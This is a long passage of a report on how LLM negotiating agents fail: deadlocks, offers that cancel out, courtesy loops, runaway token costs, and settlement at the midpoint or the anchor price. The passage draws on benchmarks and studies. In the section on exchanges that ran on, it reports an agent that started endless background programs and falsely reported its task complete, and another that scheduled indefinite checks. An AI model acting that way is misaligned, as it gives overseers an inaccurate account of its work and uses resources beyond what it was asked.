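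Each of 13 models, most of them among the strongest available in spring 2026, played 600 impossible haggles. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus made one bad deal, and the other 12 models made none. But the share of impossible haggles that a model left of its own accord ranged from 6% to 100%. The table covers eight of the models. Its first column counts every haggle that ended without a deal, and at least 94% of those were impossible ones.

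| Model | Share of haggles without a deal that the model itself ended | Share of impossible haggles in which it broke its own limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 15% | 6.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 16% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 45% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51% | 0% |

In nearly all the other cases the scripted counterpart left first, so almost no haggle reached the last round. That makes the models look better at ending a haggle than they are. If two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 haggled with each other, no script would end the haggle, and each copy might wait for the other to leave.

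The last column suggests that an agent that stays in an impossible haggle also risks breaking its own limit. All the recorded breaches by these eight models came in such haggles. Qwen3.6-Plus broke its limit in 37 of them, but 36 of those breaches were offers that the counterpart had to refuse to stay within its own limit. A counterpart that also broke its limit might have accepted some of those offers.

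Zhang and colleagues also ran 11 of the models on cases built from Amazon products, with real descriptions and price histories. None made a bad deal, and the researchers conclude that product information makes an impossible negotiation easier to recognise. The evidence for this is thin, because they compare the rate of bad deals in the product cases with the rate of voluntary exits in the original cases, where bad deals were already close to zero.

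An agent can also be too ready to leave. GPT-4o-mini's haggles were much shorter than those of the other models, and it closed only 52.2% of the possible deals, while each of the others closed at least 95%. When an agent leaves before the two sides find terms both would accept, the haggle ends in an impasse even though a deal was possible, and a tester who counted only deadlocks would miss it.

### Why an agent stays

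Many buyer prompts ask for the lowest possible price and don't say when to stop. The buyer at turn 10 has a ceiling of 60 and faces a final price of 72, and it gains nothing by leaving. If it thinks one more message has a 1% chance of bringing the seller down to 55, a gain of 5, that message is worth 0.05 on average. If the message costs half a cent, asking again still looks better than leaving. The buyer would stop only if it put the chance below 0.1%, or if its instructions set a higher cost per message, such as 10 cents.

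*TERMS-Bench* has the same gap in its main test. An agent scores zero whether it or its counterpart leaves, and by the benchmark's formulas, making another offer within the agent's limit is never worth less than leaving. So the scoring doesn't penalise a model that waits for the counterpart to go, even though a firm paying for every turn would want it to leave. A variant called bankroll mode deducts a charge for each round from the agent's cash, but its main results are cash balances and bankruptcies, which also depend on the prices agreed.

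An agent may also fail to believe a final price, or believe it and not act on it. Disbelief is often reasonable, since the seller at turn 9 was bluffing. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues gave some agents the exact odds that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterpart's hidden limit, urgency and manner, and told others the truth. They then compared the agents' gains with those of a computed reference strategy. Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of its gap to the reference when given the odds, but all of it when given the truth. GPT-4o-mini still had about 98% of its gap after learning the truth. A credible final price might therefore help the stronger model and do little for the weaker one. The experiment measured gains across all kinds of haggle, so how far this applies to the decision to leave is a guess.

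More turns did not make the agents better informed either. *TERMS-Bench* asks each agent to keep estimating the counterpart's hidden features, and every leading model's error stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds. Yet the counterpart's offers follow a pattern that an agent could use. With no noise and at its default settings, the counterpart moves 26% of the remaining distance to its limit with each new offer, so the estimate in the worked log would recover that limit exactly. A stuck agent's extra questions therefore may not yield useful information.

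In the benchmark results, these models reject bad prices almost every time, but many of them seldom end the conversation. Another common explanation for deadlocks, that models are reluctant to say no, therefore fits only their reluctance to leave. Post-training may make them too agreeable to leave, but a scoring rule under which leaving gains nothing could have the same effect. A tester could separate the two explanations by running the same impossible haggles with and without a stated charge per turn. If the agents left much earlier with the charge, the lack of one would be the more likely cause.

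### Moves that cancel out

Two agents can also change their positions at every turn without getting any closer. In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), one agent represented self-driving cars and another represented cars with human drivers. The agents bargained over right of way as a share of the road's width, with no price involved. Both ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google.

In each round both agents publicly claim a share of the road between 0 and 1. If the claims add up to 1 or less, the haggle ends and each side gets what it claimed. Otherwise it continues for up to five rounds, after which the program divides the road in proportion to the traffic on each side. The agents have no command for leaving, so every haggle without agreement is a deadlock.

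The researchers told aggressive agents to get as much of the road as possible for their side, even at the other's expense, and fair agents to seek a division that was fair to both. Each row in the table covers 135 haggles in which the agents also received general information about traffic and safety.

| Instructions | Agreement | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.85% | 3.77 |
| Only the human-driven side fair | 54.81% | 2.82 |
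| Only the self-driving side fair | 83.70% | 1.77 |
| Both fair | 99.26% | 1.10 |

The aggressive pairs deadlocked in 68% of haggles even though their prompts said that every further round would take 10% off the value of the result. Stating a penalty for delay therefore does not guarantee that agents will stop. These agents had less to lose from failing to agree than a buyer and seller would, because the fallback division still gave each side some of the road.

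One deadlock between aggressive agents, with far more self-driving than human-driven traffic, went as follows.

| Round | Self-driving side claims | Human-driven side claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.15 |

Each time the self-driving side gave up 0.05, the human-driven side claimed 0.05 more. By round 4 the self-driving side was claiming 0.70, which left the 0.30 that the human-driven side had asked for at the start. But the human-driven side had raised its claim to 0.45, and in its private notes it dismissed the latest concession as "a stalling tactic". The fallback then gave the human-driven side 22% of the road, worth 0.15 after the discount for delay. If it had kept its original claim, it would have had 0.30 in round 4, worth 0.22 after discounting.

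Suspicion alone did not cause the deadlock. In a haggle between two fair agents, the self-driving side also privately noted that the other side's concessions looked insincere. It lowered its own claim anyway, and the total fell from 1.10 to 1.05 and then to 1.00, at which point they had a deal.

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), by the same researchers, examines the messages as well as the numbers. It reports that 330 of 1,080 haggles ended without agreement. The design, random seed and agreement rates match those of their other paper, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same haggles and do not independently confirm each other.

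They looked for a pattern they call conflict escalation, in which one agent presses the other to change its position, or dismisses its argument, and the other responds by raising its claim. This happened at least once in each of the 330 deadlocks but in only 20 of the 750 agreements. Part of the difference comes from length, because deadlocked haggles always ran for five rounds and had more chances to escalate. Gemma 3 12B also labelled the messages, so errors in its labels could affect the count.

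The tone of the messages was a poor guide to the result. An agent under pressure pressed back in 43% of cases in haggles that reached agreement and 42% in those that did not. Its offers were a better guide. In haggles that reached agreement, it lowered its claim after 52% of such messages, while in deadlocks it raised its claim after 67% of them. Someone reading a log for signs of deadlock should therefore check the offers before the language.

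Neither paper reports how many of the 330 deadlocks had a constant total like the one above. In another deadlock the researchers show, the total grew from 1.05 to 1.42, so the agents were moving apart. Fair instructions had a drawback too, because 27% of agreements between two fair agents left more than a fifth of the road unclaimed.

In a price haggle, moves cancel out when the buyer lowers its offers while the seller lowers its price. If the seller goes from 88 to 80 to 75 and the buyer from 55 to 47 to 42, the gap stays at 33. A program can detect this by comparing the gap after each round with the gap one round earlier. If the gap hasn't shrunk for two rounds although at least one side has moved, the haggle is probably stuck, and the program can step in. *TERMS-Bench* forbids taking back an earlier offer, and none of the eight models in the table of exits did so in 1,800 haggles each.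 Because those models are much stronger than Gemma 3 12B, we can't tell from the comparison whether the rule or the choice of model made the difference.

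## Recognising repetitive loops and runaway message volume

Agents can also keep exchanging messages after they have settled the price. Suppose the seller in the running example offers 75 at turn 7. The buyer's agent agrees to 75 and thanks the seller but doesn't use the accept command, so the seller's model gets another turn and thanks the buyer in return.

| Turn | Agent | Message | Seller's last offer | Buyer's last offer | Tokens read before writing |
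|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Seller | Offers 75 | 75 | 66 | 900 |
| 8 | Buyer | Says 75 suits it, gives thanks, sends no acceptance | 75 | 66 | 1,050 |
| 9 | Seller | Thanks the buyer and looks forward to the sale | 75 | 66 | 1,200 |
| 10 | Buyer | Thanks the seller and looks forward to the sale | 75 | 66 | 1,350 |
| 11 | Seller | Wishes the buyer well | 75 | 66 | 1,500 |
| 30 | Buyer | Returns the good wishes again | 75 | 66 | 4,350 |

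The last column assumes 150 tokens per message and excludes the fixed instructions. If the program stops the exchange at turn 30, it records no deal because neither agent formally accepted, and both principals lose what they would have gained at 75. A set-up like Zhu and colleagues', where a separate model checks the messages for signs of acceptance, would probably have ended this haggle at turn 8.

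A loop can also occur during a deadlock, as when a buyer keeps asking for 60 after the seller has named its final price. But agents can be deadlocked while still changing their offers, and they can loop after agreeing on everything, because a deadlock is a failure to reach a deal and a loop is a repetition of messages.

### How a loop forms

An agent has to answer every message it receives unless its builder has supplied a command for staying silent. Courtesy is likely to prolong the exchange, because agents usually return thanks and answer closing questions.

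The transcript then starts to sustain the exchange, because the model writes text that plausibly follows from what it has read, and after ten messages of thanks, more thanks are very plausible. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) found this pattern in its simplest form, with two models answering each other from a seed sentence and no instructions. Many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps, and both models then kept repeating. The replies were limited to 50 tokens, which may have affected the result. Newer models often escape this kind of repetition, according to the literature reviewed in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), though models that reason at length before answering can loop in other ways.

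*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the transcript, from small models that repeat a command they have just seen fail. The researchers blocked the model from writing the same command again and recorded how often the block triggered. It triggered about half as often when the transcript described the failed command in general terms instead of quoting it, so the exact wording of earlier messages seems to encourage repetition. But deleting the failure from the transcript gave worse results than leaving it in, perhaps because the model then had no record of what it had tried.

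Blocking the repeats stopped the loop but did not complete the task, partly because 18% of the model's actions were prose where the program expected a command. The buyer makes the same mistake at turn 8. Larger models probably make it less often, but a single missed command can start a loop.

### What a long exchange costs

Each new message adds to the text that the models must read on every later turn. If all messages have the same length, the total is:

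tokens read = tokens per message × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2, where n is the number of messages

With 30 messages of 150 tokens each, the agents read 150 × 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 65,250 tokens in total. With 300 messages they read about 6.7 million, roughly a hundred times as many tokens for ten times as many messages. The table uses GPT-4.1's price of $8 per million tokens written and assumes $2 per million tokens read.

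| Messages | Tokens written | Tokens read | Cost to both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,200 | 4,200 | $0.02 |
| 30 | 4,500 | 65,250 | $0.17 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 742,500 | $1.61 |
| 300 | 45,000 | 6,727,500 | $13.82 |

If the prices in the running example are in dollars, the bill exceeds the surplus of 15 at message 313. Fixed instructions of 1,000 tokens would add 30,000 input tokens to a 30-message haggle and 300,000 to a 300-message one, but they are a significant part of the total only in short exchanges. Some providers charge less for rereading unchanged text, which lowers the bill but doesn't change how it grows.

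A program can slow this growth by sending the model only the latest messages. If it sent the last ten, the model would read about 442,000 tokens over 300 messages instead of 6.7 million. But the agent would no longer see its earlier offers and might repeat one the other side has already refused. The program can prevent this by keeping a short list of the offers made and refused.

Message volume can also grow across many haggles that each look normal. If a buyer's agent approaches 50 sellers at once and exchanges 30 messages with each, the agents on both sides read about 3.3 million tokens in total, and the sellers pay for roughly half of that. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), a paper on buying agents that negotiate in parallel, warns that such agents can amplify spam and recommends limiting how often they contact sellers. A firm therefore needs to count messages per agent and per day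 as well as per haggle.

### Exchanges that ran on

The closest documented case to a commercial loop comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office. In the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and approved financial decisions. Both agents ran on the same model, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and they talked in a Slack channel set up for them.

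Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In the excerpt Anthropic published, the phrase "ultimate final" appears once in Cash's message and five times in Claudius's reply, but neither message ended the conversation. Cash also wrote that their achievement had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes, but that figure is the agent's own claim, not a measurement. Anthropic says that firmer prompting eventually solved the problem.

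In the case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher set out to cause a loop. Two agents called Ash and Flux, both running on the model Kimi K2.5, had access to a shared chat server. The researcher, who did not own either agent, made four attempts:

| Attempt | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash should check its files until nothing had changed | Ash stopped after about three minutes |
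| 2 | Ash should monitor a file that its own checks kept changing | Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported the task complete |
| 3 | Ash and Flux should compare notes on their projects | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, then ended the exchange after about six minutes |
| 4 | Ash and Flux should each answer the other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question | The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens |

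Ash obeyed the stopping condition in the first attempt, but the instruction in the fourth made every message require another. The agents went on to design a system for coordinating their work, so they were not repeating themselves. This report counts the fourth attempt as runaway message volume rather than a loop, and a check for repeated wording would probably have missed it.

Sixty thousand tokens is small for nine days. If the figure includes everything the models read, the exchange used fewer tokens than the 30-message haggle in the cost table. If it counts only the text they wrote, it is equivalent to 400 messages of 150 tokens, and the models would have read about 12 million tokens to write them. Either way, the case is better evidence that agents may not stop than that they will quickly run up a large bill. Flux also set up a scheduled task to check for Ash's messages indefinitely,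 so it would have kept using resources even when Ash sent nothing.

Anthropic reported the "spiritual bliss" finding in the system card for Claude 4 (2025), the safety document released with the model. Copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other freely with no task, moved towards discussions of consciousness, profuse thanks and then spiritual themes. Anthropic called this an attractor state, a pattern that conversations keep falling into, and said it had emerged without intentional training. An online post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, quotes a late stage in which each turn still required a message, but the messages contained little beyond "Namaste" and a stage direction for silence.

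According to the system card passage that Nautilus reprints, when the models could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually before reaching the spiritual stage. This suggests that the lack of an exit was an important part of the cause. In *TERMS-Bench*, however, models that could leave a negotiation where no deal was possible often waited for the other side to go. A likely explanation is that a free conversation has no goal to keep an agent in it, while a buyer might stay in case the price falls.

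Giving the models a role made the pattern less common but did not remove it. IFLScience reports that in tests where the models had specific roles, including harmful ones, about 13% of interactions reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. Later models seem to settle on other subjects. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's later tests, *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 talked about the conversation itself in about half of its chats. A detector that looks for spiritual language would miss loops in newer models. Each conversation had a fixed length, so the tests don't show whether newer models would have stopped unprompted.

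*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in a task that has a natural ending. The study paired one model playing a person in distress with another playing a counsellor, using GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The program ended each conversation when it detected a farewell or after 150 turns. The agents often missed natural stopping points and continued to the turn limit, even though they had the full history and explicit instructions about length.

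Gong and colleagues don't report how often this failure occurred. The 190 paired conversations in their main dataset average 46 messages, so fewer than a third can have reached 150, although some settings had lower limits. The counsellor was also instructed to ask follow-up questions that moved the conversation forward, and a similar instruction kept Ash and Flux going.

The agents in these exchanges had no price to settle, and a buyer and seller have less reason to drift into philosophy. But haggling agents can also reply to every message with no fixed end and nobody watching. A prompt that tells a buyer's agent to answer every offer with a counteroffer keeps the exchange going, as the follow-up questions did.

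No published research appears to document a runaway exchange between deployed buying and selling agents. This is only weak evidence that such exchanges don't occur, because firms have little reason to publicise them, and trials with a round limit, such as those of Zhu and colleagues and of Liang and Xu, can't reveal them.

### Loops in the surrounding program

Some loops never appear in the conversation. Suppose the buyer's program requires every offer in digits, and the model writes "seventy". The program rejects the reply and asks the model again. If the model keeps writing "seventy" and nothing limits the number of retries, the buyer's bill keeps rising while the seller receives no reply.

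Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for this kind of fault in 6,549 public software projects that use language-model agents. Their tool reads the source code without running it. It records the model calls, tool calls, loops, retries and limits, and links the steps that can trigger one another. It then looks for paths that return to their starting point and include something costly, such as a model call, or something that grows, such as the message history. Finally, it checks whether a firm limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on what the model writes does not count as a firm limit, because the model may never write the text that triggers it.

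The search produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 filtered these to 74, and two of the researchers checked each by hand, with a third helping to settle disagreements. They confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects. The other six candidates had an effective limit that the tool had missed. The haggling examples in the table are invented.

| Fault | Confirmed cases | What it could look like in a haggle |
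|---|---|---|
| Retries with no limit | 17 | The program keeps asking for a price in the right format |
| Repeated tool calls with no limit | 16 | An agent keeps looking up market prices and never makes an offer |
| Chat between agents with no turn limit | 14 | Buyer and seller keep thanking each other |
| Workflow with no effective limit | 9 | The program sends every failed haggle back for another attempt |
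| Messages that return to the agent with no limit | 7 | An agent receives its own offer as a new message and answers it |
| Repeated runs, delegation or checking | 5 | A checking agent keeps returning an offer for revision |

Hou and colleagues counted faults that could produce an endless loop, not observed loops. Faults affected fewer than 1% of the projects, but many of those projects may not have agents that talk to each other, so the rate among bargaining systems could be higher. The count is also incomplete, since they found seven more faults when they checked the places flagged by two other search methods. The study also excludes loops whose only fault is that the messages stop making progress. A chat with a limit of 150 turns would pass its test, even if the agents had nothing left to settle after turn 8.

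The study found that a turn limit inside one part of a program may not cover a loop around it. For example, if each haggle stops after 30 messages but the program starts a new one whenever there is no deal, the agents would read about 6.5 million tokens over a hundred restarts. That is nearly as many as in a single haggle of 300 messages, even though no haggle exceeds the limit.

### Signs in the log

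**Unchanged terms.** The simplest sign of a loop is a run of consecutive messages in which neither side changes its terms. In the first log in this section, the terms last change at turn 7, so the run reaches four messages at turn 11. An alarm set to go off at four would do so after the agents had read 8,250 tokens, compared with 65,250 by turn 30.

The count should cover every term under negotiation, including delivery dates and warranties, or an alarm could interrupt useful bargaining over terms other than price. It should also ignore trivial changes. A seller that moves from 75 to 74.99 and then to 74.98 changes its price every turn but would need 100 offers to come down by 1.

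The right threshold depends on the agents. A tester can find the longest run of messages with no change in terms among the trial haggles that ended in a deal. If that run was five, a threshold of six would not have interrupted any of them. Some legitimate exchanges are long, for instance when a buyer asks several questions about the condition of a used car. Before the program records a haggle as failed, a person or an automated check should review the latest messages for an informal acceptance like the one at turn 8.

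A program can also detect repetition by comparing each message with the same agent's previous one. A simple measure divides the number of distinct words that appear in both messages by the number that appear in either. "Thank you, I look forward to the sale" and "Thank you so much, I look forward to completing the sale" share 8 of 11 words, which gives 0.73. But "Happy to do business, speak soon", which also adds nothing to the negotiation, shares only one word with the first message and scores 0.08.

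Word counts miss loops in which each message repeats a rejected approach in new words. Nakatsu and Wang (2026) call these "polite loops" in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*. A model that compares meaning would catch more of them, but it would need another call per turn and make some errors of its own.

Word similarity can also raise false alarms. "I can offer 75" and "I can offer 70" share most of their words, but the second is a real concession, so similarity is useful only when the terms haven't changed.

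**Tokens per unit of price movement.** The third sign is the number of tokens read and written over a few turns, divided by the reduction in the gap between the two sides' offers. In the original haggle that ended at 75, turns 3 and 4 used 1,050 tokens and narrowed the gap from 60 to 33, or about 39 tokens per unit. Turns 6 and 7 used 1,950 tokens and narrowed it from 25 to 9, or about 122 per unit. In the courtesy loop, turns 8 to 11 used 5,700 tokens and did not narrow the gap at all, so the figure is effectively infinite.

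The ratio tripled during a healthy haggle because the transcript grew and the concessions shrank, so a fixed threshold taken from the opening turns would stop good haggles too early. A threshold based on cost alone would allow hundreds of useless messages, because early messages cost little. At the prices in the cost table, turns 6 and 7 together cost about half a cent. The ratio is more useful for comparing prompts or models across many haggles than for stopping a single one.

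Two other counts help with cases that message logs miss. The first is the number of model calls per message delivered to the other side. It should be close to one for a simple agent, or slightly higher if the agent looks up prices before replying. If it climbs to ten while the conversation isn't advancing, the fault is probably in the program. The second is the number of times an agent says goodbye without using its quit command. One farewell may be a bluff to get a better price. A second, with no change in terms since the first, is a stronger sign that the agent has finished negotiating but hasn't quit.

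An operator who sees one of these signs should also check who sent each message. Before their planned experiment, Shapira and colleagues saw what looked like a loop, with two agents repeatedly answering each other. The owner panicked and shut one of them down, but later learned that every few messages a person had been prompting the agents to write more.

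## Recognising settlement at the midpoint of the offers

A midpoint settlement is harder to notice than a deadlock or loop because it ends in a deal, often after only a few turns. It looks like a success unless someone compares the price with both reservation prices.

### Where splitting the difference leads

An agent that splits the difference answers each offer with the average of that offer and its own previous one. If both agents do this, every new offer is the average of the last two:

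next offer = (latest offer + offer before it) ÷ 2

The table starts from the usual openings of 100 and 40, with a floor of 65 and a ceiling of 80.

| Turn | Agent | Offer | Change from the offer before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller | 100 | |
| 2 | Buyer | 40 | −60 |
| 3 | Seller | 70 | +30 |
| 4 | Buyer | 55 | −15 |
| 5 | Seller | 62.50, below its floor | +7.50 |
| 6 | Buyer | 58.75 | −3.75 |
| 7 | Seller | 60.63 | +1.88 |
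| 8 | Buyer | 59.69 | −0.94 |

Each change is half the size of the one before and goes the other way, so the offers close in on a single price. That price follows from a sum that never changes, the latest offer plus half the offer before it. The sum is 40 + 50 = 90 at turn 2, 70 + 20 = 90 at turn 3 and 55 + 35 = 90 at turn 4. Once the offers have settled, the sum is one and a half times the price, so the price is 90 ÷ 1.5 = 60. For any two openings:

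final price = (first opening + 2 × second opening) ÷ 3

The formula includes neither side's reservation price, so a seller that follows the rule can break its limit. It does so at turn 5, when it settles at 60, a loss of 5 for its principal.

The second opening has twice the weight of the first in the final price because the side that opens first also makes the first and largest concession. Here the seller, who opened first, comes down by 40 in all and the buyer goes up by 20. If the buyer had opened at 40 and the seller had replied with 100, the price would have tended to 80 and the buyer would have gained nothing. The order of the openings moves the price by 20, which is more than the width of the bargaining zone.

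In practice, one agent often proposes the midpoint once and the other accepts. With these openings the price is then 70, which gives the seller 5 and the buyer 10. Both principals gain, but only because 70 happens to fall between their reservation prices. With a floor of 75, the same openings would still give 70, and the seller's principal would lose 5. The midpoint of the openings matches the midpoint of the reservation prices when each side opens equally far from its own limit. Here the seller opens 35 above its floor and the buyer 40 below its ceiling, so the midpoint of the openings is 2.50 below that of the reservation prices.

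A program that blocks offers below the seller's floor would keep the seller from selling at a loss, but the buyer would still get the entire surplus. The seller would hold at 65 from turn 5 while the buyer kept splitting the remaining gap, so the price would approach 65.

### Signs of splitting

A tester can measure how much of the gap each counteroffer closes:

share of the gap closed = change in the agent's own offer ÷ distance between its previous offer and the other side's latest

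An agent that always splits the difference closes 50% of the gap with each counteroffer. In the original eight-turn haggle, which ended at 75, the five counteroffers after the openings closed 20%, 31%, 24%, 44% and 36% of the gap. A single 50% means little, since an agent may have good reasons to land there, but three or four in a row suggest a habit.

A trial can also show whether the reservation prices affect the price agreed. The tester writes the two openings into the transcript, so that every haggle starts from 100 and 40, and changes only the reservation prices. Half the haggles might have a floor of 45 and a ceiling of 75, and the other half a floor of 65 and a ceiling of 95. The midpoint of the reservation prices is 60 in the first set and 80 in the second, while the midpoint of the openings is 70 in both. If the average price stays near 70 in both sets, the reservation prices have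 no effect. If it rises by 10 from the first set to the second, the agents are responding to them about half as strongly as they would if they split the surplus evenly, which would raise the price by 20.

### Whether models split the difference

The most direct evidence, now old, comes from *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), in which two copies of GPT-4 haggled 100 times over an object that cost the seller between 20 and 40 and was worth between 60 and 80 to the buyer. Each new offer correlated with the average of the previous two, and the researchers concluded that both sides were splitting the difference. The correlation shows that offers fell between the previous two, but not that they fell halfway, because an agent that always closed 30% of the gap would also produce offers that track the average.

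The same study also found that when the object was worth about ten times its cost to the buyer, GPT-4 answered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41% of haggles, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. In the running example, this buyer would see a list price of 100 and offer 120. Telling the model to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 treated meeting in the middle as necessary for a successful negotiation, even when accepting at once would have been better.

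Later measurements don't support a general rule that models meet in the middle. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared how people and models negotiated a property-sized deal with a bargaining zone of $225,000 to $235,000. People settled at about $230,000, the middle of the zone, even when they could exchange only numbers, while the model buyers in that condition all fixed on $225,000, the bottom of the zone.

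*TERMS-Bench* describes four styles among its models, and only one centres on a decisive move towards the middle. In the others, models open far out and concede little, drift towards the counterpart's number, or refuse and cite a threshold. Claude Opus 4.6, selling with a floor of 49.60 to a buyer with a ceiling of 82.60, opened at 88, came down to 83 and then sold at 79. This gave it 89% of the surplus, whereas the midpoint of the reservation prices was 66.10. The buyer was a script, so the example shows that one current model can avoid splitting the difference, but not what two copies of it would do.

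Even an average price near the middle can mislead a tester into thinking that agents habitually divide things equally. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), the average price over 279 agreements was 0.513 in English and 0.263 in Korean, on a scale where lower numbers favour the buyer. Buyers opened at almost the same point in both languages, but sellers conceded much more in Korean. Language also affected which haggles ended in a deal, which may explain some of the price difference. Still, a tester who had run only the English haggles might have concluded that equal division was the agents' habit.

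### The pull of the opening price

Anchoring, the tendency of later judgements to shift towards an early number, is better documented than splitting the difference. It has a similar effect, because the opening offers again decide much of the price.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran 322 haggles in each of three conditions, using 161 items from a set of Craigslist listings. Each agent knew its own target price. In the first condition, neither agent received advice about openings. In the second, the instructions told the seller to open above its target. In the third, the buyer also learned that the seller would do this. The table converts the study's scores to a scale on which 0 is the buyer's target and 100 is the seller's.

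| Model on both sides | No advice | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 56 | 94 | 85 |
| Llama 3 | 41 | 85 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 69 | 97 | 83 |

The instruction to open high raised the average price by 26 to 44 points, and warning the buyer reversed only part of that increase. Even without advice, the four averages ranged from 41 to 73, so these pairs had no common midpoint.

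Buyers that reason at length before answering resisted high opening offers better, though not in every condition. When the seller opened high against QwQ, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5, the price rose by 18 points, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5. When QwQ was given the warning, the high opening made no difference. Without the warning, OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o, but it lost less when warned.

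In two negotiations over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150 in the first, then opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450 in the second. The opening rose by $200 and the price by $300. If the buyer's opening had stayed the same and each agent had kept countering at the midpoint of the last two offers, the price would have risen by only a third of $200, or about $67. The higher opening therefore seems to have changed how the buyer bargained, although with only one pair of negotiations, the agents' randomly assigned personalities could also explain the difference.

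Takenami and colleagues also gave the agents a satisfaction survey designed for people. In 32 of the 50 cases they read closely, the GPT-4o buyer reported more satisfaction after the high opening, despite paying more. An agent's opinion of its own deal is therefore an unreliable score. The agents had targets but no reservation prices, so the study measures how far an opening pulls the price but can't show whether an agent would follow it past a firm limit.

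Newer models are still sensitive to the opening price. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, reran the 2024 haggling game with models from late 2025. The rank correlation between opening and final price, which would be 1 if the two always rose together, was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4 in the original study. Final prices lay close to the seller's opening price, so these buyers were conceding to that price rather than averaging the offers.

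Those correlations probably overstate the effect. Ríos and colleagues measured both prices relative to the two reservation prices, which changed from game to game. Even if every seller had opened at 50 and every deal had closed at 45, the two adjusted figures would have been correlated. The openings are clearer evidence that values matter too little. Sellers whose costs ranged from 20 to 40 tended to open at round numbers, especially 50. After opening at 50, a seller with a cost of 20 can concede 30, but one with a cost of 40 can concede only 10.

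*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found the same pull with GPT and Gemini models haggling over a camera. Prices were generally higher when the seller opened at $550 instead of $520, and lower still when the buyer opened. For a given pair of openings, repeated splitting would instead favour whoever opens second, because the second opening counts double. The likely reason for the difference is that the seller's reply depends on the buyer's opening. If a buyer's opening of 40 draws a reply of 60 instead of 100, the splitting formula gives 53.33, and the buyer has gained by opening first.

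### Project Deal

A clear example of a midpoint deal over real goods comes from Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026. The company recruited 69 employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. A program then called the agents in random order in a Slack channel, where they posted items, made offers and closed deals without checking with the employees. The employees later met and exchanged the goods.

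Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, including the real one, whose deals the employees carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The 186 deals in the real market were worth just over $4,000 in total.

One seller's agent wanted about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs. The buyer's agent suggested that they "meet in the middle" at $55. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent accepted. The buyer's agent had made no earlier offer, so $55 was the middle only if that agent had started from $35. It had also said at the outset that it could spend up to $100 on the right bike. The seller's agent could have held at $75 for another turn to see whether the buyer's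 agent would accept, but it gave up $10 instead.

In one of the mixed markets, with the same seller and buyer, a Haiku agent sold the same bike for $38, so the $27 difference came from how the agents bargained. Anthropic doesn't report how many deals closed at the midpoint, and this one example can't show how common such settlements were.

Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps are significant against a median price of $12. Opening prices seem to explain some cases. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid, while a Haiku agent asked $40 and sold it for $35.

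Instructions to bargain aggressively had little effect of their own. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. A firm that wants a better price may gain more by choosing its opening price carefully than by telling its agent to sound tough.

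### Taking the first proposal

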